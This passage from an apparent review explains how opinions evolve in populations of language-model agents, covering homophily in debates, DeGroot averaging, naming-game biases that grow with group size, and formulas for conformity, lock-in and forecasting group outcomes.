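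## Does it matter who talks to whom, and how many agents there are?

In the funding experiment, any of the 18 agents can meet any other. There are 153 possible pairs, and over 90 random meetings each pair has about a 55% chance of never meeting, so two agents in the same run may read quite different things. But because the meetings are random and differ from run to run, no agent has a neighborhood, meaning a fixed set of agents that it reads, so the experiment can't show what effect neighborhoods have.

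Cisneros-Velarde's results suggest that it would matter which agents talk to each other. When half of Llama 3's agents start at full funding for Thing A and half at none, 81.7% of them end at partial funding. If the two halves never talked to each other, the population should stay split, because each half would be unanimous and unanimous Llama 3 agents keep their position on Thing A. For bombs, separating the halves should do much less to preserve full funding, because most agents abandon it even when none start out opposed.

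### Agents that mostly meet their own side

Homophily is the tendency of agents to link to others with similar opinions. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, varied it in their debates about the ship whose parts have all been replaced. Their networks grow by one agent at a time. A new agent $j$ links to an existing agent $i$ with probability

$$\Pi_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij}\,k_i}{\sum_l h_{lj}\,k_l}$$

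where $k_i$ is the number of links that agent $i$ already has. The factor $h_{ij}$ equals $h$ if the two agents are on the same side and $1-h$ if they are not. At $h=0$ newcomers link only to the other side, at $h=0.5$ they ignore sides, and at $h=1$ they link only to their own. At $h=0.75$ a newcomer choosing between two equally well-connected agents is three times as likely to pick the one on its own side.

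In a revised version of the study, 100 agents start out either strongly disagreeing (0) or strongly agreeing (6) with the claim that the ship is still the same. The disagreeing side has 50, 70 or 90 members. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debates with one random neighbor and may move one step on the scale. The researchers ran each setting ten times with two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how Llama's populations ended.

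| Disagree at the start | All links across sides (h = 0) | Moderate to high homophily (h = 0.5 to 0.75) | Links within sides only (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Mostly "agree" or "mildly agree" | Same direction, but slower and more variable | Several positions coexist |
| 70 | Mostly "agree" or "mildly agree" | A mix of moderate and disagreeing positions | Both sides largely intact |
| 90 | Mostly "agree" | Mostly on the disagreeing side | "Strongly disagree" still dominates |

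Populations of Gemma agents barely changed their opinions in any of these settings. If half the agents strongly disagreed at the start, about half still did after 100 rounds, whether they had debated opponents or allies. Who talks to whom can only affect a population's opinions if the agents change their minds when they debate.

In the bottom left cell of the table, where ten Llama agents seem to win over ninety, every link crosses sides, so each disagreeing agent debates only with the ten who agree and never with another member of the majority. If every agent took one step toward its neighbor in each round, they would all meet at 3, the neutral point, after three rounds. The population's average would have risen from 0.6 to 3 without any bias in the model. The remaining rise, to "agree" at 5, needs some other cause, and the obvious candidate is the agents' readiness to accept arguments for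 agreement.

The first version of the paper reported convergence more confidently, based on one run of each setting with Llama 3.1. In those runs, evenly split populations moved to the agreeing side within 20 to 40 rounds at every level of homophily below 1. Ten runs with Llama 3.2 show a slower and less tidy shift at homophily levels of 0.5 and 0.75. The revised version still uses only one network for each level, so an apparent effect of homophily could be due to a peculiarity of one network.

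### How can agents move if their neighbors agree with them?

The last column of the table shows that many Llama agents in the evenly split population left the two extremes. This is puzzling because, in the revised version, a debate between two agents with equal opinions leaves both unchanged. If every link joins agents on the same side, and each side starts out unanimous, no agent should ever move. Cau and colleagues report the movement without explaining it.

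This may be because the procedure begins with a small connected group of agents and applies the homophily rule only to agents added later. If the first group contains both sides, some links run between them even at $h=1$. An agent at 0 that debates across such a link can move to 1. Its neighbors at 0 are then linked to an agent with a different opinion, so they can move too, and the change can spread over 100 rounds. The first agents also tend to collect the most links, because agents added later are more likely to link to well-connected ones. Changes that start from a few early links between the sides could therefore reach a large part of the network.

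The code might also differ from the printed rule. In the first version's procedure, an agent that accepts an argument from a neighbor with the same opinion moves *down* a step, and one that rejects it moves up. That would produce movement within a unanimous group that is unrelated to persuasion. Repeating the runs with every link between the sides deleted would show whether the update rule is the cause, because opinions would still move if it were.

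Until then, the results at full homophily are weak evidence that like-minded agents talk one another out of their positions.

### Telling agents what their neighbors think

An agent in these debates reads one neighbor at a time. Cau and colleagues repeated all the runs with a line added to the prompt showing how opinions are distributed among the agent's neighbors. The links between agents stayed the same, so the comparison separates the effect of what an agent knows about its neighbors from the effect of whom it debates.

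Gemma's agents, which had hardly moved before, now shifted toward agreement in evenly split populations with little homophily. With a majority of 70 against, the agreeing side still took over at $h=0$ and $h=0.25$, but strong disagreement prevailed from $h=0.5$ upward. With 90 against, the minority grew substantially only at $h=0$. The agents seem to follow a local majority, since a disagreeing agent learns at $h=0$ that nearly all its neighbors agree, and learns the opposite at higher levels.

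The individual debates support this reading. Gemma's agents rarely moved toward the other agent's position when most of their neighbors were on their own side or the neighbors were evenly divided. They moved much more often when most neighbors were closer to the other agent.

Llama's agents responded differently. When 90 of the 100 agents started out disagreeing, populations at homophily levels from 0.25 to 0.75 had stayed mostly on the disagreeing side. Once the agents knew their neighbors' opinions, "agree" became the most common position at all of these levels. At $h=0.75$, more than nine in ten of a typical disagreeing agent's neighbors would also disagree at the start, so the extra line should have kept Llama's agents disagreeing if they followed the local majority.

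Perhaps the line makes Llama more likely to accept arguments, whatever the line lists. Giving each agent the distribution from another agent's neighborhood would test this. If populations still move to "agree", the content of the line doesn't matter much.

Another oddity in the prompt could affect either model. It offers the choices "ACCEPT" the argument, "REJECT" the argument and "IGNORE" your original opinion, but the procedure treats "IGNORE" as a decision not to move. If an agent took the wording literally and chose "IGNORE" to give up its opinion, the procedure would leave that opinion unchanged. It is unknown how much of Gemma's initial lack of movement comes from this, but counting its "IGNORE" answers would show whether the problem could be large enough to matter.

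### More links, faster agreement

Homophily concerns which agents have links, and density concerns how many links there are. Yazici and colleagues varied density in their groups of 20 Gemini agents by giving every possible link the same probability $p$. Random networks are likely to fall apart into separate pieces if $p$ is below about

$$\frac{\ln 20}{20} \approx 0.15$$

so they stayed above this value. They also ran rings, in which each agent has links only to those next to it, and groups where everyone read everyone. Opinions converged faster in denser networks, and less disagreement remained at the end.

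The DeGroot rule predicts how much faster. Put the weights that agents give one another into a square table, or matrix, with one row for each agent. One round of averaging then amounts to multiplying the list of opinions by this matrix. Roughly speaking, any disagreement is a sum of patterns, each of which shrinks by its own fixed factor in every round. The factors are the matrix's eigenvalues. The largest is 1 and belongs to full agreement, which doesn't shrink. The second largest in absolute value, $|\lambda_2|$, belongs to the pattern of disagreement that lasts longest. After the first few rounds little else remains, so

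$$\text{disagreement after } t \text{ rounds} \approx \text{initial disagreement} \times |\lambda_2|^t$$

and the number of rounds it takes to halve is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

If $|\lambda_2|$ is 0.5, disagreement halves every round. If it is 0.9, halving takes $0.693/0.105 \approx 6.6$ rounds. The three agents in the first section's example have $|\lambda_2| = 0.25$, which is why their standard deviation fell to a quarter of its previous value each round.

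Both the links and the agents' stubbornness affect this number. Yazici and colleagues told "open-minded" agents to give 60% of the weight to their own previous opinion and "self-confident" agents to give it 80%. For 20 agents of a single type, the formula gives these halving times in rounds:

| Weight on own opinion | Everyone reads everyone | Ring with two neighbors each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 35 |
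| 80% | 2.9 | 70 |

Agents in a ring are slow to agree because the disagreement that lasts longest is between one half of the circle, which is in favor, and the other half, which is against. Only agents near the two borders between the halves read anything they disagree with. At 80%, 80 rounds of discussion would be just long enough to halve that disagreement.

The researchers measured halving times in 110 discussions, which they grouped by $|\lambda_2|$. The average halving times closely matched the formula, but there were 30 groups, so each average covers only three or four discussions. The prompts stated the weights as percentages, so the agents had been told how to average. In runs without those percentages, the final standard deviation was 0.165 instead of 0.083. The match shows that these agents can follow weights set by a prompt, but it doesn't show whether parameters fitted to one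 network would hold on another.

### Speed is not destination

DeGroot's rule, which takes a weighted average of the starting opinions, predicts how fast Gemini's agents agree, but it poorly predicts what they agree on. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into "for", "neutral" and "against", the rule predicted the right one 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A small change to the example with three agents shows how one formula can be so good and so bad at once. Suppose each agent also cuts its figure by five points after each round of averaging. The group's average goes from 50% to 45% to 40%, where plain averaging would have left it at 50%. The standard deviation still goes from 40.8 to 10.2 to 2.6, because cutting every figure equally doesn't change the differences between agents. Measuring how quickly agents agree therefore can't reveal a shift that affects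 them all equally.

A pull toward a default position speeds up agreement, but a weak pull does so only slightly. If every agent in a network with $|\lambda_2| = 0.9$ moves 2% of the way toward the same default after each round of averaging, disagreement halves in 5.5 rounds instead of 6.6, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. After 80 rounds, though, the group's average has moved 80% of the way from its starting point to the default.

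Links between agents can still affect a group's final position when they determine which arguments agents get to read, as they did in Llama's debates about the ship. Changing only the density of links does not control the outcome in this way. In Fadel and colleagues' discussions, network structure also changed how often each outcome occurred, but it did not determine which one a group reached.

### A game that rewards matching

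Research on group size mostly uses a different task, the naming game. In Flint and colleagues' version, two agents drawn at random each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, with no reward for bringing the whole group to one word. Each agent remembers its last five games. It is given the rules and asked what "Player 1" should do to get the most points, but the prompt doesn't mention that there is a population.

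Running a language model for every choice would limit the experiment to small groups, so the researchers replaced the model with a lookup table. With two words and up to five remembered games, there are only

$$\frac{4^{6}-1}{3} = 1{,}365$$

possible memories. They gave each one to the model and recorded the probability of either word. Simulated agents then draw their words from these probabilities. To check the method, the researchers compared 64 of the probabilities with answers that the model actually generated. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

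One study tested four models with eleven pairs of words, starting with groups of 24 agents. In both Llama and GPT-4o, interaction amplified a preference for "Mexican" over "American", created one for "African" over "White" and reversed one for "straight" over "gay".

A preference can appear from nothing because an agent's first choice doesn't reveal how it will react to its memories. For example, suppose that agents first choose between words A and B at random, stay with a word that worked, and choose A with a probability of 60% after a mismatch. A quarter of the agents will have matched on A, a quarter on B, and half will have failed to match. The share choosing A next time is

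$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 0.55$$

Testing single agents with empty memories would not reveal this lean. In the classical naming game, an agent's lean does not change with what it remembers, and interaction can only amplify it. As far as Flint and colleagues know, the other two effects had not appeared in standard models of this kind.

### Why do larger groups become predictable?

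When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African" in groups that differed only in size, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 0.626 in the smallest group to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 in successively larger ones.

In a small group, the first few games can decide the result. If the expected share choosing A is 55%, the actual share among 24 agents typically differs from that by about ten percentage points, so B can easily take an early lead. Agents then remember that B worked and keep using it. Among 10,000 agents the typical difference is only half a point, so B has practically no chance of leading, and the small lean toward A decides the result in every run.

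The group size at which every run settles on the same word depends on the model and the words. Groups of two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" settled on the same word in every run, while Qwen's choices between "Black" and "White" still varied from run to run in groups approaching 10,000. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so an experiment with only one group size could report the opposite of what a larger group would do.

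For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. They follow the share $x_k$ of agents that have a given memory $k$:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \Big(\sum_{i,\,j} P_k(i,j)\;x_i x_j\Big) - x_k$$

In words, the share of agents with memory $k$ changes by the share that acquire this memory minus the share that lose it. The chance that an agent with memory $i$ meets one with memory $j$ is $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent ends up with memory $k$. Multiplying these and summing over all pairs gives the share that acquire memory $k$. The term $-x_k$ appears because a game replaces each player's old memory, so an agent whose memory stays the same is counted as both losing and acquiring it. Physicists call this a mean-field equation because each agent responds to the population as a whole and random fluctuations play no part.

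The equation also predicts what happens to a group that has already agreed. For GPT-4o, agreement on either "White" or "African" is stable, so a few deviating agents would soon return to the common word. Large groups end on "African" only because they start with empty memories. For Llama, agreement on "White" is unstable, and a small disturbance would start a move to "African". The two models can therefore reach the same word from empty memories but behave very differently when a group starts out agreeing on the other word.

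Flint and colleagues also let agents add brief reasons for their choices, since choosing a word is arguably not much of a conversation. The preference again grew with group size, but they did not map all three effects in that version.

### The naming game with fixed neighbors

In all these groups, as in the funding experiment, any agent can interact with any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 nodes.

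For three of the four models, agents took longer to agree on sparse networks. In networks of 10,000 agents with four neighbors each, Qwen's agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in a fully mixed population. With 16 neighbors they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. So a population can behave almost as if everyone could meet even when each agent is linked to only a tiny part of it. Llama was the exception, with some word pairs settling faster on sparse networks.

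The same word won most runs on every kind of network and at every size in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Both exceptions came from GPT-4o. Its large mixed populations always settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had four neighbors, "he" won 71% of runs among 1,000 agents and every run among 100,000. The reversal grew stronger with size, so chance in small groups can't explain it.

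Having fixed neighbors can also determine whether a population agrees at all. In mixed populations of 1,000 or more, Llama's agents never settled on either "young" or "old". With four fixed neighbors each, they reached agreement in every run. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before each game, still giving every agent four, the agents again failed to agree. Meeting the same agents repeatedly helped because it let small areas settle on a word that could then spread. For most other word pairs, these local agreements slowed agreement across the whole population, and reshuffling made it somewhat faster.

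The funding experiment's random meetings resemble the reshuffled case. If the same agents met repeatedly instead, local agreements might form there too, but nobody has checked.

### What carries over to funding?

The naming game and the funding task reward agents differently. A naming-game agent is rewarded for using the same word as its partner and loses points when the words differ. A funding agent has no reward for agreeing or penalty for refusing, and Cisneros-Velarde describes the exchanges as free of strategic behavior. The choices differ as well. Words such as "she" and "he" have no midpoint, so a naming-game group can agree only by dropping one of them. Funding agents can compromise at 50%, and the amounts they choose are not interchangeable labels.

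However, agents don't need a reward to conform. De Marzo and colleagues' prompts contain no incentives, yet their groups could still get stuck on the starting majority's opinion. This also depends on the subject, as it did not happen when copies of the model Gemma chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels.

A larger population should make the funding results more predictable too, since averaging out luck doesn't depend on rewards. The results vary widely when Llama 3's agents start evenly split on bombs: 32.8% end at no funding, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs. If the 18 agents decided independently with that probability, the standard deviation would be only about 11 points. Early meetings seem to influence later ones, so chance differences grow.

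But a predictable result need not be agreement. The three rules that fit Llama 3's multiple-choice answers about a destructive reason for Thing A make this clear. If a third of 18 agents start at each position, an average of 21.6% end at no funding. The same calculation for a very large population gives

$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 22\%$$

As the population grew, single runs would vary less around this figure, but the population would still be permanently split. Under these rules, size would determine only the proportions of the split, whereas in the naming game it determines which option wins.

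A test of whether group size matters should increase the number of meetings along with the number of agents. Ninety meetings give each of 18 agents about ten chances to change its opinion, but would leave most of 1,800 agents with none. The larger group would then appear to resist persuasion because most of its members had never talked. Giving each of them about ten chances would take 9,000 meetings.

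## Can the final outcome be predicted?

Yazici and colleagues tested whether they could predict where a group would end by averaging its starting opinions, giving more weight to agents that more of the others read. This was no better than guessing among "for", "neutral" and "against". With only "for" and "against" to choose from, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two studies from 2026 predict the outcome much better by also measuring the model's own leaning, but they seem to disagree about how much starting opinions matter. In one, starting opinions have almost no effect on where the group ends, and in the other, a large enough starting majority can decide the result.

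### Averaging with a constant pull

Probine and colleagues take the classical averaging rules and add a default position $b$ that is the same for every agent:

$$z_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\, z_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\, \bar{z}_{N(i)}(t) + \lambda_0\, z_i(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion at step $t$, from −1 (against) to +1 (for), and $\bar{z}_{N(i)}(t)$ is the average opinion of the agents it reads. The four weights add up to one. The third measures attachment to the starting opinion, and the fourth the pull toward the default. Some versions also include homophily by giving more weight to agents with similar opinions.

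The researchers ran groups of 30 agents on random networks. All the agents in a group were copies of the same model, which was Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 in a version with four to eight billion parameters. Each group discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. At each turn, one agent read up to ten posts by its neighbors, wrote a private justification and then published a post. For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, the researchers fitted the formula to 24 runs and used it to predict eight others.

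The table shows the gap between the predicted and real averages, added up over a run of about ten steps. So an error of 1.5 means the prediction was off by about 0.15 at a typical step.

| Model and topic | Averaging only | With start and default | With start and default, no neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
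| Llama 3.1, climate | 1.53 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 2.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 1.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3, climate | 1.27 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3, gun control | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Including the default position in the formula reduces the error by up to 88% (for Llama on vaccines). Including attachment to the starting position barely reduces the error without the default. Homophily reduces the error of plain averaging by at most 15%, and makes hardly any difference once the formula includes a default.

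The details of the network also matter little. Probine and colleagues tried giving every link its own weight, which always fits the training runs better because it adds numbers to adjust. On new runs, this slightly improved the predicted average for Gemma on vaccines and worsened it for Llama on climate. When they doubled the population to 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines and refitted the formula, the default reduced the error by 88% there too.

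### Where does the average end up?

The formula also gives a long-run prediction. Suppose that averaging over neighbors leaves the population's average unchanged, as it does when all agents have the same total influence on others. Averaging both sides of the formula over all agents then gives

$$\bar{z}(t+1) = (1-\lambda_0-\lambda_b)\,\bar{z}(t) + \lambda_0\,\bar{z}(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

In the long run the average stops changing, so $\bar{z}(t+1)$ and $\bar{z}(t)$ are both equal to some final value $\bar{z}^*$. Solving for it gives

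$$\bar{z}^* = \frac{\lambda_0\,\bar{z}(0) + \lambda_b\, b}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b}$$

The final average lies between the starting average and the default, and its position depends on how strongly each one pulls. The weights on current opinions affect only how long the group takes to reach it.

For Gemma on climate, the fitted values are $\lambda_0 = 0.0051$, $\lambda_b = 0.3075$ and $b = 0.3452$. If the group starts at an average of −0.5, it should end at

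$$\frac{0.0051 \times (-0.5) + 0.3075 \times 0.3452}{0.0051+0.3075} \approx 0.33$$

The average would go from −0.5 to −0.24, then to −0.06, and cross neutral at the third step. If the group started at +0.5 instead, it would end at 0.35, so two groups that started one point apart would finish within 0.02 of each other.

The assumption about equal influence hardly matters here, because on any network the starting opinions can raise or lower an agent's final opinion by at most $\lambda_0/(\lambda_0+\lambda_b)$. This limit is 0.016 for Gemma on climate and no more than 0.12 for the other eight combinations.

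However, the default helps least for Gemma on climate. The error in the average falls by 14%, but the prediction of how opinions are distributed gets slightly worse. Plain averaging was already fairly accurate for these runs, perhaps because they started close to the default.

The calculation also assumes that the pulls stay constant, but they may change in longer discussions. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* allows each pull to fade at its own rate. For the model DolphinMixtral, the partner's influence faded more than three times as fast as the topic bias. If the pull toward the default also fades, a group could stop before reaching the default.

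The formula also doesn't predict diversity well. Adding the default slightly increased the error in the variance in all nine combinations. This may be because the formula has no randomness, so it makes the agents too similar, while real agents keep writing posts that differ a little.

### How much do the neighbors add?

The last column of the table comes from a version of the formula that leaves out neighbors, so each agent's next opinion depends only on its current opinion, its starting opinion and the default. This version predicts the average nearly as well as the full formula, and slightly better in two of the nine combinations. Including neighbors helps most for Gemma on gun control, where it reduces the error by 4%.

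The agents may still influence one another. On a random network, most agents read a similar mix of opinions, so a pull toward the neighbors can look much like a pull toward one fixed opinion, especially once the whole group is near the default. The best fits usually give neighbors some weight, and there are no solo runs to show what the agents would have done without reading anyone.

The weight on the starting opinion is surprisingly small, never exceeding 0.04, even though every prompt reminds the agent of its assigned stance. Part of the reason may be how the researchers measure opinions. They calculate an agent's starting opinion from the sentence that assigns it and later opinions from its posts, and the two kinds of text may not get comparable scores.

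The default depends on the same measurements. The automatic scores agreed moderately well with the researchers' own ratings of 100 of Llama's climate posts, but were less reliable for skeptical posts. If the method scores skeptical posts as more favorable than they are, the error would look like a pull toward agreement. With only eight test runs for each combination, the smaller differences between versions of the formula may also be noise.

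### Choosing with the tally in view

De Marzo and colleagues studied a simpler situation, in which each agent supports one of two opinions, A or B. At each step one agent sees a list of all the other agents with the opinion each supports, and replies with the opinion it wants to support. It reads no arguments, has no memory and doesn't see its own current opinion. The tally is

$$m = \frac{\text{supporters of A} - \text{supporters of B}}{\text{all agents}}$$

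If 35 of 50 agents support A, $m$ is 0.4. It is 0 at an even split and ±1 when everyone agrees.

The probability that an agent chooses A closely follows

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\}$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The bias $h$ is the model's leaning, which is positive if the model favors A. The conformity $\beta$ measures how sharply an agent responds to the tally. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at a high $\beta$ a small change in the tally can change its answer.

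Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2. At an even split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, so that $m$ is −0.8, the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. The two forces cancel at $m = -0.2$, where 60% of the group supports B.

Counting A as +1 and B as −1, the expected answer is $2P(m)-1$, which equals $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. If this is higher than the current tally, the tally tends to rise, and if it is lower, the tally tends to fall. The group can therefore settle only where

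$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, this equation has three solutions. At 0.98 nearly everyone supports A, and at −0.87 about 94% support B. Both are stable, because a group that moves slightly away from either tends to return. The third solution, −0.43, is a tipping point between them. If more than about 72% of the agents start out supporting B, the group will probably stay with B, even though each agent leans toward A. Otherwise it will probably move to A.

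### When can a starting majority lock in?

A stronger bias removes this possibility. As $h$ increases, the lower stable solution and the tipping point move toward each other, until they meet and disappear. At that moment the curve $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$ only just touches the straight line $m$, so both must have the same slope. The line has a slope of 1, and the slope of the curve is $\beta(1-m^2)$ wherever the two are equal. Setting $\beta(1-m^2) = 1$ gives

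$$m = -\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

Putting this value back into the equation for where the group settles gives the largest bias at which lock-in is possible:

$$h_c(\beta) = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For $\beta = 2$, it gives $0.707 - 0.441 \approx 0.27$. A bias of 0.2 is below that limit, so a starting majority can lock in, but a bias of 0.3 is above it, so even a group that unanimously supports B should eventually move to A.

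| Conformity β | Largest bias that allows lock-in |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | none |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.61 |

De Marzo and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $h$ for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "pro-immigration" versus "anti-immigration" to cats versus dogs. The formula fitted almost all of them well. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs were in the range that allows lock-in, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

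To test the boundary, the researchers picked 20 pairs at random for each model and ran each pair ten times, for 1,800 runs in total. Every run started with 95% of the agents on the side the model leans against. Groups tended to stay on that side if their pair was below the boundary and to move to the model's preferred side if it was above. The test is demanding because the researchers calculated the boundary from how agents answer at a given tally, without fitting it to how these runs ended.

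The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the formula. The formula leaves out chance, as does the equation for very large groups in the naming game, so a locked group of 50 agents could still escape after an unlikely series of answers. Just above the boundary, a group moves so slowly past the point where the two solutions disappeared that it might look locked in a short run.

The threshold is even less sharp in small groups. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a closely related formula and notes that debates typically have only three to ten agents. Chance matters more in groups that small, so how often they end on one side changes gradually. Okawa also had ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano recommend stock portfolios over several rounds. When there was little randomness in the model's word choice, the groups settled on mostly American stocks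 within one or two rounds. This resembles the formula's prediction, though the formula fits choosing stocks much less closely than choosing between two labels.

The formula fixes the boundary, but where a pair of opinions falls relative to it can depend on the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues tried five introductions, such as describing the list as a survey or a group discussion. The S-shape stayed the same, but $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough that some pairs might allow lock-in with one introduction and not with another. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the bias tended to weaken as the group grew, so larger groups may lock in more easily.

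### The same group with a different past

If two stable results are possible, predicting which one a group is in requires some knowledge of its past as well as the model, the topic and the current conditions. De Marzo and colleagues showed this by adding agents that never change their opinion and later removing them. In one case, 50 ordinary agents running on Gemma 3 27B were choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The group changed sides when 35 fixed-opinion agents were added, and it didn't change back after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 added agents had no lasting effect.

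None of the ordinary agents could remember the visitors. The only record of them was the current list of opinions, which was enough to keep the group's position from changing.

The researchers also changed the number and side of the fixed agents gradually, first in one direction and then in the other. The group switched sides at a different point in each direction. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers measured only 50 steps after each change. If a step is one agent's answer, as elsewhere in the study, each of the 50 agents had answered about once, so part of the gap could be delay. Waiting longer at each setting would show how much of the gap remains.

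### Is conformity the right word?

The parameter $\beta$ can predict an agent's choices without explaining them. An agent that sees "biological sex classification" 40 times and the alternative nine times may be following the majority, or it may be repeating the phrase that appears most often in its prompt.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested these explanations on six open models with up to nine billion parameters. After a model had answered a question correctly, they inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. When the lines had no named speaker, the model gave up its correct answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when they only asked it to check its answer. The rate was 57.4% when they attributed the lines to numbered people and 79.4% when they attributed them to a panel of experts.

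These questions had correct answers, so the figures may not apply to contested opinions. They still suggest that much of $\beta$ could be a response to repeated text. De Marzo and colleagues' predictions would still hold for agents that read such lists, but they might fail if each agent instead read one sentence summarizing the same majority's views. Replacing the list with its totals would test this.

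### Why does the start matter in one study and not the other?

The averaging formula gives each opinion a fixed weight, so once the starting opinions have almost no weight of their own, every group must end near the same default. Even if the formula fits the data well, it can't produce two stable results. The S-shaped formula can, because how strongly an agent responds to a change in the tally depends on the current tally.

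The choice of formula doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. Probine and colleagues used several mixes of starting opinions, including lopsided ones. If starting majorities had often persisted, a formula with a single end point should have predicted the averages badly, but it predicted them well, especially for Llama.

Differences in protocol probably explain much of the rest. De Marzo and colleagues' agents see a complete tally and almost nothing else. Probine and colleagues' agents see their assigned stance, their own earlier justifications, and a few posts containing arguments, but never see the size of the majority.

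The agents also answer differently when they must choose between two labels than when they write posts. An agent that leans slightly toward A has to cast a full vote for A, and the next agent can't tell that the preference was weak. In a written post, the same agent can hedge, and its readers see a weak position. Forced choices can therefore turn slight leanings into a large visible majority.

If agents have a strong enough bias toward one answer, the group's starting answers have little influence on the outcome, even when each agent is forced to choose. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid. Each agent saw only its four neighbors' answers, "yes" or "no", and chose one for itself. In all three small models tested, the bias toward one answer was far stronger than the neighbors' influence. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness, the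 fitted values imply that an agent whose four neighbors all answered "no" would still answer "yes" about 94% of the time.

Llama 3.1 8B is also the model whose opinions depended least on neighbors in Probine and colleagues' fits, and De Marzo and colleagues found that its groups did not lock in on gender, whereas Gemma 3 27B's did. So the two approaches give fairly consistent results for the one model they share. Some of their apparent disagreement may come from different versions of Gemma, since the one that locked in so often has nearly seven times as many parameters as the one in the averaging study. Testing the same model and topic under both protocols would show how much the protocol matters.

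### Single runs and typical results

El and colleagues fitted a formula of the same family to their groups of 32 agents. In it, the probability that an agent gives each answer depends on its neighbors' current answers and its own leaning, which the formula estimates from the agent's persona and the question. They then predicted how agents would answer questions left out of the fitting.

They scored the predictions so that changed and unchanged answers counted equally, as did the two possible answers. The formula scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round from the current one. When predicting all eight rounds from the starting answers alone, it scored 61% to 77%, compared with 53% to 65% for assuming that no model ever changes its answer. In a larger group, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula scored 70% on political questions and 67% on mathematics when predicting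 every round from the starting answers.

Formulas that left out neighbors did much worse in El and colleagues' study than in Probine and colleagues', scoring close to 50% for three of the four models. The two studies measure different things. A formula can predict a group's average well without identifying which agents will change their answers, but El and colleagues' score depends on identifying them. El and colleagues also chose questions on which the models' answers varied, which leaves more room for neighbors to influence the answers.

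No formula based on the starting conditions can predict every group's outcome. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. They therefore also compared the predicted and actual overall mix of results, such as how many groups kept their majority and how many reversed it. The predicted shares were off by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for political statements. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate how often groups will reverse their majority, but not to predict whether a particular group will.

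A formula that predicts individual agents more accurately can predict the group's average less accurately. One that is wrong about 10% of agents still gets the average right if its mistakes are split evenly between the two sides, while one that is wrong about only 5% misses the average by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to +1, if all its mistakes favor the same side. Mistakes can also grow over a run, because each predicted round becomes the starting point for the next.

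In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) checked this on 9,455 of El and colleagues' runs. Including the neighbors' opinions improved predictions of single agents in all 16 settings. It also improved forecasts of the group on new questions overall, but how much depended on which questions and networks Itkin used. In further experiments, watching the start of a discussion was very useful for forecasting the rest. For agents running on Qwen, a simple two-state model fitted to the first three rounds forecast the later rounds better than a network model adjusted to the same three rounds.

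### What would a funding forecast need?

The funding experiment has three positions, so a tally of A against B isn't enough. Okawa's formula extends to any number of options. The probability of choosing option $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{(\lambda n_k + h_k)/T}}{\sum_l e^{(\lambda n_l + h_l)/T}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of opinions the agent sees in favor of option $k$, $\lambda$ is the strength of conformity, $h_k$ is the model's leaning toward that option and $T$ is the amount of randomness. With little randomness, the agent nearly always picks the option with the highest value of $\lambda n_k + h_k$.

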